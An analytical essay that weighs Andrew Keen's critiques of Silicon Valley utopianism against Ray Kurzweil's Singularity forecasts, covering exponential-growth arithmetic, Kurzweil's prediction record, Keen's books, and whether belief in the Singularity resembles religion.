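# Andrew Keen's critique of the Singularity, transhumanism and Silicon Valley utopianism

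## What the Singularity and transhumanism promise, and who Andrew Keen is

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer, a former internet entrepreneur and the host of the interview show *Keen On America*. Since the mid-2000s he has argued that Silicon Valley sells utopias, and he is similarly suspicious of the Singularity, transhumanism and claims about superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a time when people merge with machine intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, which he predicts will happen in 2045. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Kurzweil invented neither idea, but he added graphs and dates to them and became the public face of the movement.

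### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. He had worked on text-recognition software, synthesizers and devices for the blind, and he recalls in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) noticing that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because they do not work. So he began to collect data on how fast technologies improve.

For his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines of the 1890 US census. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on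 a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and the slowdown gives engineers a reason to look for the next one. Kurzweil therefore thinks that a limit on silicon chips would not be a limit on computing.

He argues that people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he offers a simple model. In it, V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, since better knowledge makes better machines, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better machines produce knowledge faster. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, so both grow exponentially. He then adds that people invest more in a technology that is paying off. If spending also grows exponentially, k rises and growth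 becomes faster than exponential.

He extends the law from computers to technology in general, estimating that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of the century moves at twice the old pace, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth at 1,024 times, the century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the old pace, which is the figure he gives.

Kurzweil expects machines to match people next. In 2001 he put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that each perform 200 calculations per second) and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. The software would come partly from copying the brain's design and partly from machines that learn by reading. Since 1999 he has given 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text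 messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He thinks machines will then quickly surpass people. Computers already have the advantage in speed and memory, and one computer can copy a skill to any number of others, while a person who learns French cannot transfer that knowledge to a friend.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI in the 2030s by connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the artificial part of the mind to soon become far larger than the biological part. Much of his optimism depends on this merger, which would make AI an extension of people rather than their competitor. He also insists that "singularity" is a metaphor, since growth rates would stay finite but a person without the enhancement could no longer follow what was happening.

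### Thirty doublings

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical history of the idea, quotes Kurzweil's best-known figure, that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. A billion is about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is 1.07 billion). If all 30 happened in the 16 years between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, intelligence would double every 6.4 months on average.

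The underlying hardware trend is much slower. Kurzweil now estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, sixteen years allow twelve doublings, a gain of about 4,000-fold, while the 30 doublings needed for a billion-fold gain take forty years. The remaining factor of roughly 260,000 would have to come from better software, more spending, or starting the count earlier. (Forty years before 2045 is 2005, the year he published *The Singularity Is Near*.) His 2024 book more modestly predicts that minds will grow "many millions-fold". A million-fold gain in sixteen years takes 20 doublings, one every nine or ten months, which is still faster than the hardware trend.

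The sixteen-month doubling time is also awkward for Kurzweil because it is longer than he expected. In 2001 the doubling time was a year, and his model had it shrinking. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had risen a billion-fold since his student days at MIT and would do so again in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. His later numbers have a dollar buying about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is still spectacular exponential growth.

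### What the argument takes for granted

Kurzweil's prediction depends on continued growth. He grants that every technology eventually reaches its limits, so a successor must arrive in time. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nothing guarantees one. It gives the example of travel speed, which rose through successive S-curves of trains, cars, aircraft and rockets until May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour. That record still stood when the book came out. In 2005, Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon at about this time, but they have not.

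The same chapter cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that the research effort behind Moore's law grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the doubling time stayed at about two years. The trend held, but the finding counts against the model, in which extra resources should speed up growth. If ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, exponential growth lasts only as long as researchers and funding keep increasing, as they have so far.

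Kurzweil's argument also depends on computing power turning into intelligence. He calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Even with the right software, intelligence may not grow as fast as computing power. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasília, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. If intelligence in general behaved the same way, thirty doublings of computing power, roughly a billionfold increase, would improve it by thirty equal steps. Thirty steps beyond the best human mind might still change everything, but "a billion fold" would then describe the hardware, and nobody has a unit for measuring such an increase in intelligence.

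The merger depends on a separate technology, brain-computer interfaces, which has progressed poorly. According to the same chapter, noninvasive brain scans were not noticeably sharper in 2024 than in 2000, and Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that the interfaces had fallen behind his schedule, which he blamed on safety concerns.

### AGI, superintelligence and transhumanism

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Kurzweil's wording has changed. In 2005 he meant AI that exceeds human intelligence, but in Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he meant a computer that "can do anything a human can do". Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best human experts in every field. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a system in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent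 machine". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

Transhumanism is about people and what is worth wanting for them, whereas both of those terms describe machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and its declaration listed ageing, limited intellects, suffering and confinement to Earth as parts of the human condition that people might redesign. Kurzweil told Science Friday that medical progress gives people back about four months of life expectancy for every year they live, and that somewhere between 2029 and 2035 it will give back the whole year, which he calls "longevity escape velocity". He also expects AI to build a convincing likeness of his father, who died in 1970, from letters, DNA and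 other people's memories.

The Singularity combines these ideas, but a person can accept some and reject others. Good expected superintelligence and worried about keeping it under control; immortality played no part in his argument. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 paper, foresaw a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which does not imply eternal life. Conversely, a person may want medicine to slow ageing and think AGI is centuries away. Whether superintelligence will arrive is therefore a separate question from whether it is good to live longer or forever.

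### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil asks for trust partly on the basis of his record. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He scored 115 (78 percent) as correct and another 12 (8 percent) as "essentially correct", for a total of 86 percent. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within the next year or two. He argued that the book had specified decades and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. In a later podcast, TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he described the 86 percent as correct "within one year".

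He graded his own predictions, and did so generously. He had predicted that computers in clothing and jewelry would be common, and he counted iPods in shirt pockets as fulfilling this. He had also predicted a dozen networked computers on and around each person, and got close to that number by counting every processor core as a computer.

Outsiders have judged Kurzweil's predictions more harshly. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded, each in a different random order. The grades split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he had 34 volunteers grade up to 105 statements each from the same book's forecasts for 2019, and they rated more than half of the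 predictions strongly wrong. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, using a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited as evidence that Kurzweil was accurate.

The gap between 86 and 7 percent reflects how predictions are scored as much as how well Kurzweil predicts. Whether a vague forecast counts as true depends on how lenient the judge is. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses his claim, made on stage in 2005, that computers would disappear by 2010. If "disappear" means shrinking to fit in a pocket, much of his audience may already have been carrying such computers when he spoke. Easy forecasts also inflate scores. One of Armstrong's volunteers recalled marking as false a bold prediction that long-distance roads would be intelligent, then having to mark as true the qualification that local roads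 would still be mostly conventional. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely for taking the other side of other people's bad bets.

Armstrong's numbers deserve the most weight because several people graded a fixed list of Kurzweil's predictions, though they had no other forecaster to compare him with. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out a pattern that is more useful than any of the totals. Kurzweil overestimates how fast hardware and biology will change and does much better on software. His life expectancy forecast fits this pattern. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and he has since moved that date to 2029 or later.

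Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI, by contrast, has come to look more plausible. He notes that experts in a 2018 survey expected it around 2060, but that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date by May 2022. The date looks even less eccentric in late 2026. His forecasts about machines therefore have a better record than his forecasts about bodies, on which the transhumanist part of the promise depends.

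### Andrew Keen

Keen studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, spent time at the University of Sarajevo in what was then Yugoslavia, and taught at Tufts, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In 1995 he returned to Silicon Valley and founded Audiocafe, an internet music start-up, with money from Intel and the software company SAP. It closed in April 2000, and he then worked for several other technology firms, including one as director of global strategic sales. He later wrote four books: *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), on websites whose users supply the content; *Digital Vertigo* (2012), on social networks; *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015), on the internet's economic and social costs; and *How to Fix the Future* (2018), on remedies. In 2010 he started an interview show, *Keen On*, on the technology news site TechCrunch. He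 interviewed Kurzweil in 2012 and now publishes the show on Substack as *Keen On America*.

Keen writes as someone who took Silicon Valley's money and promoted its ideas. He has stayed close to the industry. He lives in San Francisco, and in 2013 he founded FutureCast, a series of salons for entrepreneurs, investors and technologists hosted by AT&T and Ericsson. This experience gives him some authority on how the industry describes itself and what it promises investors and the public, but much less on whether a machine will match a person by 2029, since his work was in founding and selling, not AI research. His company's failure may also have given him personal reasons to turn against the industry, although many founders who failed in 2000 still believed in it.

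## Keen's case against Silicon Valley's utopias

### Web 2.0 and Marx

In February 2006 Keen attacked Web 2.0 in The Weekly Standard, a conservative American magazine. Web 2.0 was then the fashionable name for websites whose users make the content, such as blogs, Wikipedia and YouTube. CBS News reprinted the essay as *Web 2.0 Is Reminiscent Of Marx*. The essay already contains most of the arguments he later made about technology.

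Keen describes a lunch in Palo Alto with an entrepreneur who had once invested in Audiocafe and now had a company making tools for publishing blogs, films and music. The man, who owned a $4 million house a few blocks from Steve Jobs's, promised to "smash the elitism" of the film studios and record labels. Keen thought he sounded more like a Marxist than a capitalist, and called Web 2.0 a "grand utopian movement" that joined the counterculture of the 1960s to the digital enthusiasm of the 1990s.

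The comparison with Marx depends on one passage of *The German Ideology*, where he writes that under communism a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner, without making a trade of any of these. Keen rewrites the passage for Web 2.0, whose users will be authors before lunch, film directors after it and musicians by nightfall. In both versions, ordinary people realise themselves by doing the work of specialists.

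The likeness doesn't go much further. Marx's hunter can change occupation at will because "society regulates the general production", so the necessary work still gets done. Web 2.0 had no such plan. The entrepreneur meant to own the platform and keep his house, while his users would still have their day jobs. The comparison also gives no reason to expect Web 2.0 to end as communism did, since a company that hosts blogs can't police people as a state can. Keen's list of believers is also a problem, because it ranges from Jobs to the law professor Lawrence Lessig, whom he calls an intellectual property communist. Samizdata's *The future is drowned by dross* (2006), a post on a libertarian blog, called the mixture of New Left and libertarianism an awkward fit and suggested that it might be a straw man. Zimmer (2006), in *Keen*, noted the criticism of the Marx comparison but thought Keen had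 a point about the utopianism and solipsism of Web 2.0 talk.

Keen's argument about Moore's law is stronger. He accepts that chips improve on schedule but objects to the unspoken belief that each advance brings "an equivalent improvement in the condition of man". Kevin Kelly, the writer and former editor of Wired, told a TED audience that people have a moral obligation to develop technology, and Keen replied that they have a moral obligation to question it. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's graphs, which plot calculations per dollar and could be accurate even if nobody were better off.

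His defence of the old media is weaker. He says their purpose is to find and reward elite talent, and argues that Alfred Hitchcock needed a studio, Bono needed a record company's marketing, and the novelist W. G. Sebald needed a publisher with taste. He also mocks an advertisement that imagined Kafka with a website. But his three examples are all artists the system found, and he never asks how many writers publishers missed.

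### Amateurs and experts

Keen developed the cultural half of the essay in *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007). Shortly before the book came out, he described the cult of the amateur in *The Anti Web 2.0 Manifesto* (2007) as the "most seductive delusion" of digital utopianism, because it suggests that everyone has something interesting to say.

Keen opens *The Cult of the Amateur* by confessing that he "peddled the original Internet dream" and lost his faith on a two-day camping trip in September 2004. The host was Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher who popularized the term Web 2.0, and the two hundred or so guests all talked about the coming "democratization" of media, business, government and even expertise. Keen had come to discuss how technology could bring Bob Dylan and Bach to more people, but he found that the others wanted everybody to make their own music. "Everyone was simultaneously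 broadcasting themselves, but nobody was listening," he writes.

Keen argues that newspapers and encyclopedias pay people to check what they print, and readers know whom to blame for a mistake, whereas anonymous contributors aren't accountable to anyone. He says free content takes readers and advertising away from the institutions that pay for checking, so the public loses reliable information even if no amateur lies. In his example, every free listing on Craigslist is one less paid listing in a local newspaper.

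Keen's examples support this unevenly. He describes a crude YouTube satire of Al Gore, seen by 120,000 people, that looked like one man's hobby until the Wall Street Journal traced it to DCI Group, a Washington lobbying firm with ExxonMobil among its clients. The liars were professionals, but the story does show that anonymity let a lobbying firm pass as an amateur and that a newspaper found it out. Keen also follows the Wikipedia entry on Ken Lay, the former head of Enron, on the day Lay died. At 10:06 the entry gave the cause as apparent suicide, at 10:08 as a heart attack, at 10:11 as suicide from guilt and at 10:12 as a heart attack again. Keen sees a site that cannot settle on the truth, but neither wrong version lasted more than two minutes, and a printed encyclopedia could not have reported Lay's death until its next edition.

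Many reviewers complained that Keen looked only at the bad cases. The libertarian magazine Reason called it a book of "spectacular elitism" because Keen would not admit that users had made anything worthwhile. Lessig thought it so full of errors that he set up a wiki for readers to list them. In *Collaborative Society* (2020), the social scientists Dariusz Jemielniak and Aleksandra Przegalinska add that Keen lumps profit-making platforms together with non-profit projects such as Wikipedia and Linux, and that some amateur work is as good as professional work. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who had left to start an encyclopedia with more room for experts, was friendlier. He welcomed the book as a reality check but thought it was a caricature.

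The economic step in Keen's argument is better supported than the cultural one. Local newspapers lost their classified advertising to free websites, and volunteers have not replaced most of the reporting it paid for. Nobody knows whether the web has kept the next Hitchcock from emerging.

### Privacy and solitude

Five years later, in *Digital Vertigo*, Keen (2012) turned from what people publish to what they reveal about themselves. He begins in a corridor of University College London, in front of the corpse of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, who left instructions for the college to exhibit his body in a glass-fronted case. Bentham also designed a prison in which inmates would never know whether the inspector was watching. Keen, holding a BlackBerry and with followers to update, saw a resemblance between Bentham and himself.

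The book's central exchange took place over breakfast in Oxford, where Keen had come to debate Reid Hoffman, the founder of the professional network LinkedIn. Hoffman believed that online networks would bring people closer together. Keen asked him about people who don't want to be on the network. Hoffman seemed hardly able to imagine them, and answered with Aristotle's remark that man is by nature a social animal. Keen took his argument from the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who in 1890 defended a right "to be let alone".

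Hoffman's answer misses the question, since people can be social and still want time alone. But Keen needs to show more than that some people like solitude, because nobody has to join LinkedIn. His own work is better evidence. He says his job is to grab attention on Twitter and Facebook, so leaving them would hurt him professionally. Once enough people join a network, those who stay out are at a disadvantage, even though no one forces them to join.

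Other founders at the conference talked the same way. When Keen asked Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, what the future was, Stone replied, "The future will be social." Keen points out that these men already owned much of that future. In 2003, Hoffman and a partner had paid $700,000 for a patent on social networking, and LinkedIn's 2011 share sale made Hoffman a multibillionaire.

### Promised equality, concentrated wealth

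Money becomes Keen's main subject in *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015). Silicon Valley had promised that the internet would spread opportunity and weaken the powerful. Publishers Weekly quotes Keen as saying that "it hasn't transformed the role of either power or wealth in the world." He argues that the internet has deepened inequality and destroyed jobs.

The mechanism is the winner-take-all market. A network becomes more useful to each member as others join, so people gather on the largest one, and the company can serve another million of them at little extra cost. A photo app, unlike a town's photo lab, can serve everybody. One or two firms therefore take most of the revenue in each market, and they need few employees. Their users supply the photographs, reviews and personal data for free.

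Keen's main example is a contrast between Kodak and the photo-sharing app Instagram. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'The Internet Is Not the Answer' challenges 'the centers of digital power'*, gives his figures. Facebook paid a billion dollars for Instagram when it had 13 full-time employees, or about $77 million per employee. Kodak closed 13 factories and 130 photo labs and laid off 47,000 workers. The contrast is weak evidence that Instagram caused Kodak's losses, because the reviewer notes that printed photographs were dying out before such apps existed, and Kodak counted those losses from 2003, seven years before Instagram's launch. It is better evidence of how few people now share in the value of a successful company.

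Reviewers again found the book one-sided. Keen wrote that people are the internet's "victims rather than beneficiaries", but the Los Angeles Times' *Andrew Keen rages against the machine* (2015) argued that they are both. The reviewer accepted Keen's concern about inequality but found no reply to the argument that innovation may help the global economy in the long run. In *An Internet to Love and Hate*, Philips (2014) thought Keen was often right but unwilling to admit that companies and users both gain. Philips is a venture capitalist, so he has an interest in the matter, but his objection is fair. Someone who uses a free map every day gets a benefit that counts of jobs or billionaires don't include. But such benefits don't fulfill Silicon Valley's promise that the internet would spread power, because a monopoly can also provide a useful map.

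### More's law and the five remedies

*How to Fix the Future* (2018) is about human agency, meaning people's power to choose, through politics, law and their own conduct, what technology does to their lives. In its first chapter, *More's Law*, Keen watches Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programs, tell a Berlin audience by video that societies are losing "a sense of agency". Keen takes this as the book's central question. He writes that machines keep improving and people do not, because there is no human version of Moore's law. He draws on the business ethicist Dov Seidman, who told him that technology cannot solve moral problems and that people must now play "moral catch-up".

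Keen calls his alternative More's law, after Thomas More, who published *Utopia* in 1516. More's islanders live well because of their laws and customs rather than any invention. Although Keen had spent twelve years attacking utopias, he had always objected to the belief that technology will improve society by itself, so he can still hope that people might improve it.

Keen proposes five remedies: regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, choices by workers and consumers, and education. Governments can break up monopolies and protect data. New firms can compete by offering what the old ones lack. In remarks published by Singapore Management University, Keen predicts that scarcity will make privacy valuable and some entrepreneurs rich. The wealthy can accept the duties that come with their power, and workers and customers can organise or leave. Schools can teach skills that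 machines perform badly.

Keen cites the industrial revolution as evidence that this can work. It brought terrible conditions, and people responded with labour laws. In Roland Berger's interview *Andrew Keen on How to Fix the Problems Technology has Created*, he says that "we always break the future and then we fix it", although it takes "a generation or two". He wants people to speed themselves up and slow the machines down a little.

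That timetable suits factories and social networks much better than it suits the Singularity. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, a repair begun in 2018 would be finished between 2043 and 2078, while Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045. Keen would have to argue either that Kurzweil is wrong about the speed or that societies can react faster than they ever have, and his historical examples support neither claim.

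Fortune's review of *How to Fix the Future* (2018) called the book "truly important" but short on specific, practical ideas. It credited Keen with calling for reforms to data privacy and gig-work law and for a serious discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

### What Keen says about Kurzweil

Keen wrote little about the Singularity in these books. The opening chapter of *The Cult of the Amateur* does not mention it, and the index of *Digital Vertigo* has no entry for Kurzweil, the Singularity or transhumanism. The clearest passage is a single sentence in the first chapter of *How to Fix the Future* about "prophets of the 'Singularity'", naming Kurzweil, who "still insists that this synthesis will inevitably happen by 2029". Keen replies that people are, "for the moment at least", no faster, no smarter and no more self-aware than in 1965.

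Keen gets the forecast wrong, because Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for AI that matches people, not for the merger of humans and machines. A reader relying on Keen's version could wrongly conclude in 2030 that the merger prediction had failed. Kurzweil can also accept Keen's reply. He agrees that brains have stayed much the same while computers have improved, which is why he wants to connect the two.

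Keen then suggests that the world may be heading for the opposite of the Singularity. He calls this the "Duality", a widening gap between people and smart machines, and between technology companies and everybody else. His 2015 book had already made the argument about the second gap. That gap could widen even if machines never become conscious or superintelligent, so Keen can worry about it without taking a view on Kurzweil's predicted dates.

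Keen had put the question to Kurzweil in a December 2012 TechCrunch interview about Kurzweil's new book, *How to Create a Mind*. In the introduction to the interview, *Keen On… Ray Kurzweil*, he calls the book "both infuriatingly brilliant and brilliantly infuriating". He reports Kurzweil's view that IBM's Watson, Apple's Siri and Google's self-driving cars were steps towards computers that would match the human mind by 2029, and that entrepreneurs could find many opportunities along the way. He then asks whether Kurzweil is right and what truly intelligent machines would do to the human mind.

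Keen leaves both questions open. He questions the forecast without refuting it, since he offers no argument that computing power will stop growing or that it will fail to produce intelligence. In the second question, which is his own, he assumes for the sake of argument that the machines arrive and asks about the people. His breakfast question to Hoffman, about what becomes of those who would rather not merge, would also have fitted here.

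### The argument he reuses

Keen's critique of the Singularity therefore extends his critique of the internet. In both, he argues that somebody promises liberation and presents it as inevitable, that a small group stands to profit, and that the promise leaves out the harm to people. All of this appears in the 2006 essay's account of one lunch, where the entrepreneur promises to free the artists, Moore's law makes progress look like a law of nature, the investor gets the house, and culture suffers. In *Digital Vertigo*, the promise is connection and the loss is privacy. In the 2015 book, where Keen says less about inevitability, the promise is equality and the loss is jobs. By 2018, he was saying in Literary Hub's *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?* that a technology meant to "spark a new Renaissance" had instead undermined people's ability to make their own history.

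Kurzweil's Singularity fits the pattern well. He promises greater intelligence and longer lives, on a schedule extrapolated from a graph. He told Keen about the opportunities for entrepreneurs, but his forecast gives less attention to what people might lose.

But a forecast can fit the pattern and still be true. Railways made some promoters rich and still carried passengers. Knowing who profits from a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't replace the check. Keen does find a gap in the reasoning when forecasters call a future inevitable, because a trend in chips doesn't determine what laws people will pass or which machines they will agree to use. The harms a forecast leaves out also have to be judged case by case. Keen could point to closing newspapers for Web 2.0, but he could only ask what the harms of the Singularity would be, since nobody has yet merged with a machine.

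### Controversy as a method

O'Reilly said in the Dutch documentary *The Truth According to Wikipedia* that Keen was "looking for an angle, to create some controversy and sell a book", and that his critique had no substance. The blog post *Web 2.0 is Marxism?* had similarly speculated that Keen designed his 2006 essay to provoke bloggers into replying.

Keen himself admits in the afterword to *The Cult of the Amateur* that he was aiming for a polemic, according to *Keen review* (2007) in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. A writer on an LSE blog recalls him telling a seminar, "I am interested in building my brand as an author and a polemicist", and concluded that Keen doesn't really believe his own work. That conclusion goes too far, since a man can build a brand on opinions he holds. O'Reilly had a financial interest too, since he sold books and conferences about Web 2.0.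 If a financial interest discredits an argument, it discredits both men's, and Keen is badly placed to object to that test after making so much of the entrepreneur's house.

Keen's polemics weakened his argument more than they cast doubt on his motives, because he blamed the internet for so much that a reader can't tell which charges he could prove. The LSE writer lists the ills he attributed to it in 2007, among them pornography, gambling, the death of newspapers and the end of the family. The Los Angeles Times' *Attacking the excesses and distortions of the Internet* (2015) still complained that he threw stones "pretty indiscriminately", though it thought the book had a lot to recommend it.

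Keen partly answers this in 2018 by turning to remedies. He tells readers to avoid "either idealizing or demonizing technology" and travels to Estonia and Singapore looking for things that work. Slager (2018), in *Introduction Seije Slager to Andrew Keen*, observed that Keen had softened just as everyone else came to agree with him. After the fake news explosion and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, remarks that had once seemed like trolling sounded like mainstream analysis. Those events support his warnings about privacy and unreliable information but not his claims about lost artistic talent, and Lessig's list of errors still stands.

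Keen's new position in *How to Fix the Future* is much like the LSE blogger's earlier reply to *The Cult of the Amateur*. The blogger had compared the internet to the railways, which changed people's sense of time and place, though people still had to manage the results.

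## Whether belief in the Singularity is a religion, and whether that counts against it

In 2018 Keen wrote of "prophets of the 'Singularity'", a comparison with religion that other critics have taken much further. In *Thought Experiments*, an interview with Kurzweil, Cory Doctorow said he couldn't tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". When AP (2025) asked Kurzweil whether he considers AI his religion, he eventually answered "Yes".

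### Keen's interviews on the subject

Keen has put the comparison to several guests. Carolyn Chen, a sociologist at Berkeley, discussed her 2022 book *Work Pray Code* on his show. She had interviewed more than 100 Silicon Valley workers and concluded, according to KQED's *How Big Tech Turned Work Into a Religion*, that work has literally become their religion. Her subject is the workplace, and an engineer can find spiritual meaning in a job at a payroll software company without believing in the Singularity. She told Common Good that her questions "aren't about what is true" but about how religion functions in society. Lit Hub's notes to the episode, *Carolyn Chen on Why Big Tech is Now Also Big Religion*, introduce her without giving Keen's opinion.

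Joe Allen, a guest on *Keen On America* in July 2023, was closer to the topic. He wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book about transhumanism and what he calls the "war against humanity." According to the show's notes, he studied cognitive science and human evolution in relation to religion at Boston University and became transhumanism editor of *War Room*, Steve Bannon's show. The notes don't include Keen's opinion of Allen's claim about a war against humanity.

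In November 2026, in *An AI Communion of Saints*, Keen (2026) asks whether AI offers a new religion or a copy of an old one, and decides that it is "a digital replica of traditional faith". He is introducing the journalist Sam Kestenbaum, who had written in Harper's about Americans who summon spirits through ChatGPT. Kestenbaum met them at the Conscious Life Expo in Los Angeles. They think the spirits were always there and that a chatbot reaches them as a Ouija board does, only faster. One man in Mississippi says he heard from his spirit, Verya, for years before ChatGPT existed. They don't think the machine itself is alive.

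Keen is discussing what some users do with a chatbot, though a reader could easily take the sentence as a judgment on the whole industry because its subject is "AI". The users' séances don't depend on whether human-level AI arrives in 2029, or at all, and Keen doesn't mention the laboratories' forecasts there.

### What a critic can mean by "religion"

A critic who calls belief in the Singularity a religion may mean that it descends from religious hopes, with a machine in God's place. Or they may mean that people hold it because they want to escape death, or that believers have framed it so that no event could refute it.

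The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made all of these charges in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He mainly criticized the fear, which Bostrom had set out in a book, that a machine would improve itself beyond human control and destroy humanity. He thought Kurzweil's hopes belonged to the same set of beliefs.

Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a strange claim. Suppose people in robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who takes the inside view questions them about their reasons, and may find no flaw after an hour. A listener who takes the outside view notices that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult.

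He uses both kinds of argument himself. Some of his inside arguments, which have nothing to do with religion, are that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know that it can be maximised, that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Intel's best designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip again.

Cegłowski's outside arguments include a comparison with religion. Under the heading "Religion 2.0" he says that the imagined AI is all-powerful, all-knowing and either benevolent or the Devil, which lets atheists "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". He counts four ways in which superintelligence offers immortality. One is to rebuild the dead from other people's memories, as Kurzweil hopes to do with his father. He also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

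Keen makes only the argument from descent, since a replica is a copy of something older. In those notes he doesn't ask whether the spiritualists fear death or whether anything could prove them wrong. He had reasoned the same way when he compared Web 2.0 with Marxism. In both cases he finds an old belief inside a new one, which is a good answer to people who claim to have invented something.

### Descent from religious hopes

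Belief in the Singularity does resemble religion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, told AP that ancient apocalypses promised a new world and a glorious new body to live in it. He thinks Kurzweil and others make the same promise but replace God with "cosmic science laws." In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres compares the Singularity to the Rapture and the freezing of corpses to resurrection. Torres left an evangelical church, became a transhumanist, and later left that movement too. Some believers accept the comparison. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein quotes Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, on the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity: "In my mind they're the same thing."

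Showing that belief in the Singularity came from religion is harder than showing that it resembles religion. Cabinet (2017) presents the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin as Kurzweil's unacknowledged forerunner. His name appeared often in Wired in the 1990s, so Cabinet treats it as telling that *The Singularity Is Near* doesn't mention him in six hundred pages. But his name would also be missing if Kurzweil had taken nothing from him.

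Even if belief in the Singularity were proven to descend from religion, that would show only where the idea came from. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, infers from the parallels with older prophecies that warnings of AI doom matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, and Cegłowski's own talk contains a good counterexample. The alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and physicists eventually learned how. The same branch of physics led to the atomic bomb. An official in 1940 who dismissed transmutation because of its mystical past would have made a serious mistake.

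History can help more modestly, by suggesting a starting probability. Prophets have often predicted the end of the world and have been wrong every time, so anyone who groups the Singularity with those prophecies will start with a very low probability. Someone who groups it with Kurzweil's technology forecasts for 2009, about half of which Armstrong's volunteers marked as right, will start much higher. The resemblance to religion doesn't settle which comparison is right, so one has to return to the inside view and look at the chips and the software.

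### The wish to escape death

Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, puts the psychological case well. He thinks people evolved religious patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that the secular tech world, "obsessed with immortality", has fallen back on them. Kurzweil is an obvious example. He takes hundreds of pills and supplements daily, hoping to live long enough for technology to extend his life further. He was born in 1948, so the medical turning point he predicts for 2029 to 2035 would come in his eighties, about as late as he could expect to live to see it.

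If Kurzweil believes in the Singularity because he wants to live, a short calculation shows how much a listener should discount what he says.

Suppose a listener gives the Singularity a 20 percent chance, and then hears an enthusiast predict it. If the enthusiast wants it badly enough to predict it regardless of the evidence, he is equally likely to predict it whether or not it is coming, say 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, the listener's probability after hearing him is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.18 / 0.90, which is still 20 percent. If another forecaster follows the evidence, and is three times as likely to predict the Singularity when it is coming as when it is not, say 90 percent against 30, the listener's probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent.

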